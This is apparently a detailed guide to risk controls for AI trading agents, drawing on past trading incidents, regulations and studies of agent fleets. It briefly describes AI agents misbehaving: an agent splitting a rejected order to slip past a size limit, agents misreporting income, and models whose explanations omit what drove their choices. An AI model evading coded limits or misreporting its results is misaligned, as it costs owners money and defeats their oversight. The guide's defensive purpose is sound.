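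Two Sigma's employees had noticed weaknesses in the firm's models long before. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that the SEC's January 2025 order against the firm itself also accused it of breaking a whistleblower protection rule. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the allegations, and repaid the $165 million to clients. In September 2025, Jonathan Stempel reported for Reuters that prosecutors had indicted Wu, who they said was a fugitive, over a scheme that brought in $23.5 million in pay.

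The basic safeguard is to require a second person's approval before anyone changes a model that is trading real money. The firm can also compare its models' forecasts regularly and investigate if two supposedly independent models suddenly start to agree. The same risk exists without a dishonest employee if an agent can edit its own code or instructions, or if a software provider updates the underlying language model without telling the owner.

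### An agent that lost track of its holdings

Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, is the only case here that involves a language model. In February 2026 it lost track of its token balance and sent a stranger far more tokens than intended. Reports disagree about what the tokens were worth, and any valuation is uncertain because the quoted price of a thinly traded token is a poor guide to what a large sale would bring in. Some observers suspect that the episode was staged, so it is weak evidence about how often agents make such mistakes.

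This type of error is plausible, though, because a language model works from the text it is given, and after a restart that text may not include its latest trades. Ordinary code can read the balance from the wallet or broker before every transaction and reject any transfer above a fixed amount, even if the agent's own record of its holdings is wrong.

### Would better forecasts have helped?

Of the incidents here, only Zillow's was caused mainly by a wrong forecast. Several of the best-known failures did not involve a bad prediction. Knight was filling customers' orders, and Citigroup's trader and the seller in the flash crash were trying to reduce risk. Even with perfect forecasts, Knight's system would have failed to count the shares it traded, and Citigroup's trader would have typed the wrong number. Two Sigma's copied forecasts may have been accurate, and any fund that could keep holding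 the positions that lost money in August 2007 recovered most of the loss.

Earlier warnings were more common. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally used test data to set prices in the live market. Knight repaired that system but, according to the SEC, did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In May 2018 Citigroup meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not notice the rejected sale in time, which cost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority also repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls in the years before the 2022 error. An owner whose agent makes a $20 mistake should therefore ask what would have happened if the order had been a thousand times larger.

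But these incidents are a poor guide to how much money bad forecasts lose. Regulators investigate firms for breaking rules or disrupting markets, not for making honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong. A sudden loss is also easier to recognize as an incident than a slow decline, because it has a date and usually an identifiable cause. A list of incidents would leave out the decline of the strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated, whose average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007.

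Slow losses can add up to as much as a faulty order. Suppose 200,000 people each give an agent $2,000. The agents place no faulty orders, but poor forecasts and trading costs lose 0.05% of the money each trading day. After a year each account is down by about 12%, or $235. Together the owners have lost $47 million, almost as much as Citigroup lost from a faulty order in 2022.

Controls designed for sudden failures would be slow to catch a gradual loss like this. Every order could pass its size and price checks, and a kill switch that stops the agent after a 10% drawdown would take about ten months to trigger. Comparing the agent's results with a simple rule's might reveal the problem sooner, but a loss this small can look like bad luck for a long time.

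## Limits enforced outside the model

An agent's owner can require every order to pass a chain of coded checks before it reaches the market. These checks can enforce the kind of hard limits that Citigroup and Knight lacked. Wang and colleagues built Raven-Agent this way so that its limits would hold even when the model was confidently wrong.

### One oversized order, eight checks

These settings might suit a $10,000 account that trades shares:

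| Check | Setting | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted instrument | 20 named stocks | An order for an obscure token | Too much of a permitted stock |
| Fresh data | Price under 60 seconds old | Trading on a dead price feed | A recent price that is wrong |
| Price collar | Within 2% of the last price | Paying $60 for a $50 stock | The wrong quantity at the right price |
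| Order size | $2,000 | An extra zero | Many small orders |
| Position and leverage caps | $2,000 per stock, no borrowing | Repeated orders for one stock | Several positions that fall together |
| Loss per position | Sell after an 8% loss | A loss that grows during the day | A sudden fall while the market is closed |
| Drawdown halt | No purchases after a 10% drawdown | New bets in a long losing run | Further losses on open positions |
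| Kill switch | One command cancels all orders | Orders still waiting in the market | Losses on open positions |

Suppose the agent decides to buy $2,000 of ROAR but confuses dollars with shares, and orders 2,000 shares at $50 each, for a total of $100,000. ROAR is on the list, the price is three seconds old, and $50 is the market price, so the order passes the first three checks, but the size limit rejects it.

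The agent reads the rejection and splits the order into 50 orders of 40 shares. Each is worth exactly $2,000 and passes the size limit. The position cap should accept one and reject the other 49, but only if it counts orders still waiting in the market as well as shares the account already holds. Otherwise, an agent that sends all 50 at once gets them all past the cap. The broker would refuse to fill more than the account could pay for, but by then the whole $10,000 could be in one stock.

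If the cap works, the account ends up with the 40 shares the agent intended to hold. The remaining checks matter if the trade goes badly. The stop-loss starts selling after an 8% fall, but it does not guarantee the sale price. If ROAR slides to $46 during the day, the stop-loss sells and the account loses about $160. If ROAR closes at $47 and opens the next morning at $35, the stop-loss sells at around $35 and the account loses about $600.

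A $600 loss is 6% of the account, too small to trigger the drawdown halt. But if the agent holds five such positions in similar companies and all five open 30% lower, the account loses $3,000 before the halt takes effect. Raven-Agent guards against this by capping the money committed to a single event. Its drawdown halt only blocks new positions, so existing ones can keep losing money.

All eight checks would pass a $2,000 purchase based on a worthless forecast.

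### What the US and EU rules require

The law requires brokers to run checks like these. In the US, the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC later enforced against Knight. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue), or that give their customers such access.

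Under the *Market Access Rule*, according to guidance from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, a broker must check each order before it goes out against preset credit and capital limits, and against price and size limits meant to catch mistakes and duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the limits, so it can't simply let an exchange set them. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

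Each broker sets its own limits. FINRA criticises brokers that can't show why their limits are reasonable, that exempt some types of order from price checks, or that raise a limit for the day and forget to lower it afterwards. It also recommends a substitute for missing data, such as the previous day's closing price. Citigroup's system had none when its price feed failed.

The rule is meant to protect the broker, other firms and the market, and it protects the customer less. A broker with a $1 million order limit will pass an agent's order to put an entire $10,000 account into one stock. The rule also covers only securities, so it doesn't apply to Bitcoin.

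The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its article on *Pre-trade controls on order entry* requires price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, and a limit on the number of messages a firm can send. The collars have to work over a period of time as well as order by order. Otherwise an algorithm could keep pushing the price down, with each sell order within 2% of a price that its previous order had lowered. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, lists a fifth control, a limit on how often a strategy can repeat automatically. This would catch an agent that missed a confirmation and kept buying ROAR every minute.

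ESMA published the briefing in February as non-binding guidance for firms and national regulators. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader can override it or get around it by splitting the order. It recommends that firms apply size limits to the original order, each part of it, and the running total of the parts. It also recommends that dismissing a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order again, rather than the single click that was enough at Citigroup.

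In the briefing, ESMA also expects firms to consider the signals their systems might act on, including those from generative AI, when they set their limits. It suggests that firms consider a new test after retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier, so moving an agent to a new language model would probably qualify. The rules still apply when a person approves each order if a computer chose the price, quantity or timing.

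RTS 6 also requires a kill switch. The EU text in Better Regulation's *Kill functionality*, unchanged since January 2018, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though this doesn't have to be done with a single button. Cancelling orders leaves the firm's positions open, so *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the full text of RTS 6, also requires a plan for managing them. Firms must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

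Both sets of rules apply to firms, so a private owner who wants a $2,000 limit has to find a broker that offers one or program the check themselves.

### What happened in DX's two fleets

The longest record of trading agents in use suggests that the settings around a model affect its trades more than the written strategy does. This record is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a September 2026 paper from DX Research Group, which ran both of the fleets it describes.

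DX Terminal Pro ran for 21 days from 26 February. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real ether, a cryptocurrency, and in each account the model Qwen3-235B traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value rests mostly on their popularity. According to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), users set sliders for trading activity, risk tolerance, trade size, holding style and diversification, and could add a written strategy. Code checked each trade the model proposed, and users could pause the agent or order an emergency sale.

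The median account ended with about 49% of its starting value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that made ten round trips, buying and selling with its whole account each time, lost 37% to fees. Owners as a group still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, presumably because the larger accounts did better or kept more of their money uninvested.

DXAP opened in June, and the study follows it to 15 August. Users created more than 500 agents, mostly running on the model Qwen3.7-plus, and around 100 were active at a time. The agents traded perpetual contracts at live prices from Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Most agents started with $10,000 of simulated money, and most trades were simulated. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000, including $69,000 in fees. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for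 a sample of Hyperliquid's retail traders. Real losses would probably have been larger, because the simulation filled orders at the current price, charged no funding, and liquidated positions about twice as late as the exchange would have.

Leverage did not respond to risk at all. The study sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by how much prices had moved in the 24 hours before the trade:

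| Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

With leverage of 5, a price fall of about 20% uses up the money behind a position, and the exchange liquidates it. A fall of that size was about 13 times a typical daily move in the calmest group, but little more than twice one in the wildest. The agents also took larger positions in wilder markets, so a typical hourly move meant a gain or loss of $11 in the calmest group and $88 in the wildest. Code could have prevented this by lowering the leverage cap as volatility rose, for example from 5 in the calmest group to about 0.9 in the wildest.

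The 205 liquidations accounted for 74% of gross losses, and 128 of them (62%) came from agents with a momentum strategy and the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held only about 11% of the positions. None of the 411 momentum positions with a lower frequency setting ended in liquidation. Users chose these settings, and those who chose the maximum may have wanted more risk in other ways too, so the slider may not have caused all of the difference. Even so, the platform could have identified these high-risk agents from their settings before they placed a trade.

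To test exits enforced by code, DX recalculated the results as if every position had carried a stop-loss at 2% and a profit target at 4%. This added 39 basis points per position, with a 95% interval from 21 to 57. About 60% of the gain came from positions that had ended in liquidation. The rest came from positions that were not liquidated, where agents often failed to take profits before the price reversed. In 43% of all positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, yet nearly half of those positions closed at a loss. The fleet was still unprofitable with the fixed exits. Even the best of the 16 exit rules DX tried lost 9.5 basis points per position, although its interval included a small profit.

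DX also tried to reduce risk through a prompt that required agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. They did so in 45% of entries and took positions of the same size anyway. Under the simulation's terms, exchanges would have liquidated 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of the others. DX explains the difference by saying that agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. The comparison doesn't prove that stating it made them take more risk.

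A more promising idea is to screen each order after the agent writes it. A small neural network flagged the riskiest tenth of orders and caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, while a simpler check caught 57. About 89% of the network's flags were false alarms, and DX calls the result provisional.

Even the layout of the screen affected what the agents bought. DXAP listed the three biggest gainers, and the agents chose the third-ranked contract 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The choice of model seemed to matter less. DX gave three leading models the same 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

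DX builds the software around the models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that this software matters most. But it also published its own agents' losses and retracted three earlier findings. The leverage and liquidation results come from one platform where nearly all agents ran on the same model, so agents on other platforms or models may behave differently.

### When a written instruction is enough

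The rule in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* to hold 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets worked much better than DX's prompt. It cut the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points on average. These results come from backtests of one model on nine stocks and funds, with two runs in each of three periods.

Different instructions probably explain much of the gap. The cash rule gave the model a number to act on, while DX asked its agents to report a number and set no limit on it. When DXAP users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The models in *Beta, Not Alpha* never borrowed, even in accounts that allowed positions worth twice the owner's money. DXAP's high leverage therefore probably came more from its settings and its users' instructions than from a general tendency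 of models to borrow.

But an instruction that works on average can still fail on a particular order. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. DXAP agents also traded far more often than their frequency slider allowed when the written strategy called for it. Agents followed the slider more closely in DX Terminal Pro, where those on the lowest activity setting traded at 4.0% of their decisions if the text pushed them to trade, and at 1.5% otherwise. Wang and colleagues report that in Prediction Arena, the live Kalshi test, models often did not follow risk guidance in the prompt, but the coded 15% cap and the checks on available money still limited their trades.

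An agent that obeys a written $2,000 limit 99% of the time and places 500 orders a year will break the limit about five times a year. The owner can tolerate that if each breach is a $2,500 purchase in an account without leverage, but the limit has to be enforced in code if one breach could be a $100,000 order with borrowed money.

A written instruction is enough when a breach would lose little money and be easy to reverse. It is also the only option for rules that need judgement, such as "avoid companies whose accounts look doubtful", though code can still limit the loss from a bad judgement. Rules that must act between the agent's decisions also need code. The agents in *Beta, Not Alpha* made decisions only after every fifth trading day, so a written 8% stop-loss could leave a falling stock in the account for days. Including the coded limits in the prompt also helps, because the agent may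 otherwise waste turns proposing orders that the code rejects.

Owners who start from published research designs will have to add the code for these limits themselves. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined the seven of 15 designs that came with public code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. They also lacked the code that sends orders to a broker, so they were not ready to trade as published. None of the 15 papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond.

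The limits also have to be stored where the agent can't change them. If an agent can edit files on the computer that stores its $2,000 limit, it can change the limit. Keeping the limits at the broker, or on a separate machine with its own password, prevents this.

### What limits cost

A stop-loss sells after a price has fallen, so it does worst when the price recovers. If ROAR drops to $46 for ten minutes and returns to $50, the account has lost $160 that it would have kept by holding. The owner could make the code wait before selling, but in a real crash the wait makes the loss larger. Widening the stop isn't reliable either. In the most volatile quarter of DXAP's positions, wider stops worsened the result by 69 basis points per position. A smaller position with the same stop loses less whether the price recovers or keeps falling.

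Limits on total investment have a similar drawback. In *Beta, Not Alpha*, a written rule to keep 30% in cash at all times improved GPT-5.6 Luna's return by 11.9 percentage points in the falling market of 2022, but reduced it by 21.4 points in 2020, when the market crashed and recovered. The effect of enforcing such a rule in code would also depend on the market.

A cap can also block a trade that would reduce risk. Suppose a $10,000 account holds $8,000 of technology shares, and the agent tries to sell short $4,000 of a technology fund before an important announcement. The trade would halve the account's exposure to technology, but long and short positions together would come to $12,000, or 1.2 times the account. A leverage cap of 1 that adds up all positions would reject the hedge. A cap on the difference between long and short positions would accept it, but would also accept $50,000 of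 long positions against $49,000 of short ones. Such a portfolio can lose on both sides, as the funds of August 2007 did. Using both caps solves most of the problem. For example, the owner could limit the difference to the value of the account and the total to 1.5 times that value. A drawdown halt also needs an exception, so that the agent can still sell what the account holds.

Protective orders can fail as well. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new DXAP positions had no stop-loss or target, because the system had reached a quota on such orders and did not try again. The agents had opened the positions successfully, so an owner who checked only the purchases would have seen nothing wrong. A kill switch can also leave positions unprotected if it cancels stop-loss orders along with all other open orders.

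DX considers the most valuable improvement to be a single order that opens a position and places its stop-loss, so that if one part fails, neither goes through. Where a broker doesn't offer this, the owner's code can check a few seconds after each purchase that the stop-loss is in place, and sell the position if it isn't.

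## Checking forecasts before they become orders

The owner needs a record of the forecast behind an order, made before anyone knows the result, because coded limits don't test forecasts. Without that record, an agent that expected ROAR to reach $55 within a month can call the purchase a long-term investment after the month ends and the price has fallen short.

### What the agent should record

In their survey of forecasting agents, Xu and colleagues count a prediction as a forecast only if someone can later score it against an outcome. "ROAR looks cheap" fails this test because it has no deadline and no probability. A usable record might look like this:

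| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | ROAR will trade at $55 before it trades at $46 |
| Probability | 60% |
| Horizon | 10:02 on 2 November 2026 to the close on 2 December. If the price reaches neither level, the forecast counts as wrong |
| Price at the time | $49.98 to sell, $50.02 to buy |
| Simple forecast | 44% |
| Data seen | Prices up to 10:01, the latest quarterly report and 14 news articles, with saved copies |
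| Model and prompt | Exact model version, prompt version 12 |
| Intended size | 40 shares, about $2,000 |
| Reason | The market has overreacted to the loss of one large customer |
| What would prove it wrong | A second large customer leaves, or the company cuts its sales forecast |

The simple forecast is the trade's break-even probability. It is also the chance that the price reaches $55 first if it has no tendency to rise or fall and there is no deadline. The agent's forecast is 16 percentage points higher, which assumes the agent has enough information to justify the difference.

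A single miss can't show that 60% was the wrong probability, so the last entry lists evidence that would count against the reason for the trade. If a second customer leaves, the agent should sell even if the price hasn't moved yet.

The model can write the record's claim, probability and reason. Ordinary code should fill in the prices, data and version numbers, because a model can misstate them. The code should also reject any order without a complete record. FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) similarly suggests that brokers using generative AI store prompts and outputs, and track which model version they used and when. The agent should not be able to edit a record after filing it.

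The agent should also record the forecasts it doesn't trade on. If it trades on one forecast in ten, this gives the owner ten times as many results to score, and the owner can see whether the forecasts it traded on were any better than the rest.

### When the agent should abstain

The simplest check is a threshold. For example, the agent might trade only if its probability is at least 10 points above the break-even level. Stating the threshold in the agent's instructions can work to some extent. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), both Gemma 27B's confidence and the threshold in its instructions influenced whether it declined to answer.

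Stronger models aren't necessarily better at abstaining. *EARS* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on eight kinds of task and found that models that were more accurate at acting tended to be slightly less accurate at abstaining (a correlation of −0.25). Code can apply the threshold to the recorded probability every time, and it can also block trades on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if the agent was tested only on stocks that typically move less than 4% a day, and ROAR has started moving 9%, those tests are a poor guide to the accuracy of the agent's ROAR forecast.

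Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the agent's own past errors. Suppose 99 forecasts like the one in the table have resolved. The owner lists the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome in each case, from lowest to highest. The tenth lowest is, say, 38%. For a new forecast, the owner keeps every outcome to which the agent gives at least 38%. If new forecasts resemble the old ones, the outcomes kept will include the true one at least 90% of the time. With ROAR at 60% and 40%, both outcomes are kept, so the agent abstains. At 65% and 35%, only the rise is kept, and the agent may trade.

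The 90% includes forecasts where the method keeps both outcomes and so can't be wrong. If the agent abstains on those, and they make up 60% of its forecasts, all the errors fall among the 40% it trades on, so up to a quarter of its trades could be on the wrong side.

Markets also change, so new forecasts may stop resembling the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that if the new cases are harder, the true outcome falls outside the set more often than promised. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contained the truth, dropped by less than 1% in the mildest case and more than 70% in the worst. Standard tests for changed data flagged all eight tasks, so they did little to identify which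 would fail badly. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a partial remedy that gives recent errors more weight. This suits gradual change better than a crash, when there are hardly any recent errors to use.

Some market changes don't show up in an agent's inputs. Suppose prices used to recover after bad news and now keep falling. The headlines and price charts look the same as before, so the agent is just as confident. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves that no summary of a fixed model's uncertainty about individual stocks can detect such a change better than chance. In simulations on up to 100 AI-related US stocks, such a summary was barely better than chance at spotting the days when a stock-ranking model failed. None of eight ways of adjusting trades by the width of conformal intervals brought a measurable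 gain. Only the results of past forecasts can reveal this kind of change, so an owner needs to keep scoring an agent's forecasts after it has passed its tests.

### Second opinions

The easiest way to check a forecast is to run it several times. If five runs give ROAR probabilities of 60%, 45%, 71%, 52% and 38%, the agent has no stable forecast to trade on. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, DX gave models the same recorded market situations three times each and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, while two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. All the models' choices were about as good as chance, and the choices that changed did no worse than those that stayed the same.

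A second model is more useful for checking forecasts if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each model misses 20% of faulty forecasts. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faulty forecasts get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% still do. The second model should come from a different developer and make its own forecast before it sees the first one.

Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, tested agreement between models as a filter on evidence. Several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4, separately gathered information about a company's finances, its share price, the news and social media. The software split their reports into single claims, grouped the claims that matched, and scored each group:

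consensus score = *α* × share of models that made the claim + (1 − *α*) × how closely their versions match

When *α* is 0.5, a claim scores 0.78 if two of three models made it and its match is 0.9. The trading agent then relied mainly on high-scoring claims.

In simulated trading of Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024, this filter raised the average return from about 10% to 26% and the largest drawdown from about 3% to 8%. The return per point of drawdown hardly changed, so taking larger positions might have had a similar effect. Adding fixed indicators calculated from past prices raised the return by another percentage point and slightly reduced the drawdown. A separate "risk manager" stage brought no consistent benefit, because it mostly repeated the trader's decisions.

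The 2024 prices may have been in Grok 4's training data. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test with live information from 1 January to 18 February 2026, and again found better returns and lower risk than with single models. Both tests were short and covered only three large technology companies. The researchers also warn that the filter can discard a correct claim that only one model found. This could cost a trader money, because the market is more likely to have missed a fact that most models missed.

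The owner can also compare the agent's forecast with the simple forecast in the record. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. DX abandoned three apparent edges after finding that they only repeated information already visible in simple market data. As outcomes become known, the owner can score each pair of forecasts, such as the agent's 60% and the simple 44%, using a measure like the Brier score, and stop paying for the agent if the simple forecasts do as well.

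### How long it takes to verify a hit rate

Suppose an agent predicts whether stocks will rise or fall, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and the agent is right 55% of the time. The number of independent forecasts needed to tell the two apart is roughly:

(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 keeps the risk of mistaking luck for a real difference at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the agent's skill if it exists. Smaller advantages take far longer to confirm:

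| True hit rate | Independent forecasts needed | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 10 weeks |
| 55% | 780 | 9 months |
| 53% | 2,180 | 2 years |
| 52% | 4,900 | nearly 5 years |

Forecasts made on the same day are rarely independent. If an agent predicts that 20 technology stocks will rise and the market falls, most of the 20 will fail together. With an average correlation of 0.3 between the results, they are worth only about three independent forecasts:

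20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3

At 20 forecasts a day, confirming a 55% hit rate would then take about 260 trading days instead of 39. DX found a problem of similar size in its own data. Treating every trade as independent made its margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, so it needed about six times as many trades. Overlapping forecasts make this worse, because a month-long forecast made on Monday covers almost the same period as one made on Tuesday.

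The owner should also fix the review date in advance. The p-value of one DX result (the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 to 0.0277 as new data arrived. An owner who checks every day and stops at the first good number will sometimes promote an agent that was only lucky. Running two identical copies of an agent gives a rough idea of how much results can vary by luck. DX found a spread of about $3,500 in the results of groups of agents with identical prompt templates.

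### From paper trading to larger sums

A small real stake lets the owner collect evidence about real trading costs while limiting the loss. For an owner with $10,000 to invest, the stages might be:

| Stage | Money | Promote when | Demote or stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper trading | None | 200 forecasts have complete records, and the agent has explained every rejected order | Records are missing or wrong |
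| Small stake | $500 | The equivalent of 780 independent forecasts beat the simple forecast, and trades are profitable after costs | The account has a 10% drawdown |
| Larger stake | $2,500 | The agent meets the same standard for another year | Recent forecasts do worse than the simple one |
| Full account | $10,000 | | The same conditions apply |

The agent should stop at any stage if it places an order without a record, and it should return to paper trading whenever it gets a new model or prompt.

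The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but paper trading should mainly test whether the process works. Two hundred forecasts are too few to establish a 55% hit rate, and simulated orders usually fill more easily than real ones. At the second stage, the owner can compare the price of each real purchase with the simulated price. If the simulation shows $50.02 and the agent paid $50.10, the simulation understated the cost by 8 cents a share. When measuring profit, the owner also has to include open positions at their current value, because an agent that sells its winners and keeps its losers can show a profit on every completed trade while the account shrinks.

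Deciding when to demote an agent is hard because a good agent can have a bad run. Suppose the owner demotes any agent that gets fewer than 50 of its last 100 independent forecasts right. An agent with a true hit rate of 55% would fail this test about 13% of the time, while an agent with no skill left would fail it only 46% of the time.

Sanderink tested a more elaborate rule, which stopped trading when the stock-ranking model's recent results were poor. The measure behind the rule correctly distinguished a good day from a bad one in about 72% of pairs, while a measure based on the VIX did no better than chance. But the rule kept the model out of the market 47% of the time and cut its Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.88, while the largest drawdown in crises only improved from 7.4% to 6.7%. These are simulated results for one group of stocks, but they suggest that an owner should reduce the stake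 when results are weak and stop completely only for faults such as missing records.

### What human approval adds

If an agent proposes 100 orders a day and the owner spends five minutes on each, reviewing them takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. At 30 seconds each, the review takes 50 minutes, but the owner has time to read only the order, not the 14 articles it is based on.

People also tend to check less as they get used to approving. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would make some of the extra approvals reasonable. Habit could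 be a bigger problem in trading, because a programmer can run code to see if it works, while a bad forecast often makes money anyway.

A clearer interface may not solve this. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people overlooked early mistakes because they expected the agent to correct itself later, but a trading agent can't take back an order that has already filled.

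Approvers can also reject good decisions. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) had 409 people, mostly students, trade three artificial stocks for three weeks. Rising stocks were slightly more likely to keep rising, so the best strategy was usually to keep winners and sell losers. Some participants had help from an algorithm that followed this strategy. When they could overrule it, they did so 21.9% of the time. Participants whose algorithm never traded overruled it only 12.0% of the time, although they had far more reason to intervene.

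Gaudeul and Giannetti scored how closely people's trades matched the best strategy, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for never trading. In the first week, participants who couldn't overrule the good algorithm scored 0.55, those who could scored 0.32, and those who traded alone scored 0.02. The first group scored well below 1 partly because the algorithm decided in only half of the rounds. Even the best strategy was right 54.8% of the time, so participants could hardly have recognised it from a week of results. Many seem to have judged the algorithm by its luck, since 25% of those whose algorithm had been least successful chose to use one in the final week, compared with 41% of those whose algorithm had been most successful.

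The experiment put human judgement at a disadvantage, because a computer generated the prices and participants had no information that the algorithm lacked. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) studied managers who did have such information. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets most prices, but managers who follow fashion trends can overrule it. In the first experiment, the company blocked some of the managers' changes that its software ranked in the less promising half. Profit on those items rose by 237%, probably so much because some of them had been losing money. In the second experiment, blocking all the managers' changes had no significant effect on profit, and blocking the more promising half reduced profit.

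*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found a similar split at a car-parts retailer. Managers' overrides lowered profit overall, but managers did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing. Human involvement can also reduce returns very little when there are few decisions to make. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* reports that fully automatic rebalancing did only slightly better than investors who responded to a robo-adviser's alerts.

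An owner should therefore overrule the agent mainly when they know something that is missing from the agent's list of the data it has seen. They should write down that information and score the override like any other forecast. To keep the workload manageable, software could send the owner ten of the 100 orders each day, such as those with the largest claimed edges and a few chosen at random. Reviewing these would take 50 minutes at five minutes each. The owner can also have someone plant a few faulty records among them to measure how many errors the review catches.

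### Whether an explanation is evidence

A good explanation makes an order easier to approve, but it may not describe how the model reached its forecast. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the explanation includes it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews several such experiments. Models, including recent reasoning models, often used the hint and left it out of their explanations.

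A model can also justify a decision it argued against. In the simulations in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), software drew each action at random according to the model's probabilities, separately from its written answer. When other agents could see the explanations, the action contradicted the model's argument in 27.2% of decisions. The software then asked the model for a new explanation, and the model often gave one that fitted the action. This design caused much of the mismatch, so 27.2% is not an estimate of how often trading agents contradict themselves.

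An explanation can describe the evidence correctly and still support a bad decision. In one test in *Loyal Agents* (2026), the most common error was reading the evidence correctly but drawing a conclusion it did not support. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) found that agents wrote justifications for holding stocks that tend to move together, and that separate risk software then cut those positions.

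Explanations are still useful for finding mistakes, such as the missing oil price in Raven-Agent's trace. But a reviewer who finds no such gap has learned little about whether the probability is right.

An agent's report of its results needs checking too. Some DX agents reported income from funding payments on a platform that paid none. DX therefore uses reconstructed fills (completed trades), not what agents write, to decide whether an experiment has worked. An auditor can rebuild the account's positions and profit from the broker's list of fills, with their times, prices, quantities and fees.

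Suppose the agent writes that it sold 40 shares of ROAR at $55 for a profit of $200. The broker's list shows that only 15 shares sold before the price dropped to $48. The account has made $75 on those and is down $50 on the other 25, so its profit is $25. The agent may have assumed that its order filled completely. Software messages can also be wrong. In one DX test, 14.9% of the agents' requests to other software failed even though the connection reported success.

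Xia and colleagues recommend linking each explanation to an order number and a saved copy of the market data. If the agent says it delayed a purchase because the gap between buying and selling prices was too wide, an auditor can measure the gap in the saved data.

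## What happens when many agents make the same forecast

Checks on one agent can't show how many other agents have made the same forecast. Agents that run on the same few models and read the same news may all buy a stock and later all sell it, which economists call herding. Limits that protect each account can then add to everyone's losses, as some funds' stop-losses probably did in August 2007.

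### Ten agents with the same stop-loss

Suppose ten agents each bought 40 shares of a small company at $50 each, and each account has a stop-loss at $46. Few people trade this stock, so every sale of 40 shares lowers the price by 50 cents. An agent that sold alone at $46 would lose $160.

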